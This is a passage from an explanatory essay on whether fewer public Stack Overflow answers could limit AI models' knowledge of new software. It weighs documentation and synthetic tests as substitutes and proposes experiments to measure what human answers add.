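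The company that runs the chatbot may still be able to learn from the conversation, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues thought that this could turn ChatGPT's early lead into a lasting advantage. A shortage of public answers would then hurt universities and developers of open models more than it hurt OpenAI. Chats are also weaker evidence than public threads of whether an answer was good. A user who pastes in an error message shows that the last suggestion failed, but one who leaves may have solved the problem or given up. There is no second expert to point out that the code works but has a security flaw.

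The main argument against a shortage is that models have other ways to learn about new software. A library's developers publish its documentation, source code and tests, and an AI system can write thousands of small programs that use the library and test which ones work. In mathematics, models can train on machine-checkable proofs. A laboratory with enough computing power can produce such examples without waiting for anyone to ask a question.

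These sources don't replace everything people used to post. Many Stack Overflow answers explain why software doesn't behave as its documentation says it should. Suppose a function ignores its time limit whenever a company's network sends traffic through a proxy server. The manual won't cover this if the developers don't know about it, and an AI system will discover it only if someone sets up a test with that kind of network. On Stack Overflow, the first programmer to solve the problem could have posted the solution for others to find.

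AI's recent progress suggests that the missing answers haven't held models back much overall. The major mathematical results that Goldberg describes came in 2026, as new questions on Stack Overflow were dwindling.

However, a model can get much better at mathematics without knowing any more about problems in a new software library. These results also cannot show whether progress would have been even faster with more human answers. They make a general shortage look less likely, but gaps in knowledge about new, obscure or hard-to-test software are quite plausible.

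An experiment could measure how much human answers add to documentation and code as training data. Developers could choose 200 software libraries and train a model on the documentation and code for all of them, but remove every public question and answer about a random half. They would then test the model with new questions about all 200. If it did equally well on both halves, documentation and code would be adequate substitutes for human answers. If it did worse on the half without human answers, the developers could add verified AI answers for 50 of those libraries and see whether the gap closed. The test would have to include some questions whose answers experts must judge, because using only code that a program can check would favor the kind of AI data that is easiest to verify.

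A comparison of old and new software would need less computing power but would be harder to interpret. Models may do worse on a library from 2026 simply because it is newer and has fewer users. Researchers could allow for this by matching each new library with an older one that had a similar amount of documentation and public code one year after its release, and testing models that date from the same point in each library's life. If the newer models answered routine questions just as well but did worse on undocumented faults, that would suggest they lacked information that programmers used to share in public. General improvements in models could mask such a loss in the overall score, so comparing routine questions with undocumented faults would be more informative.
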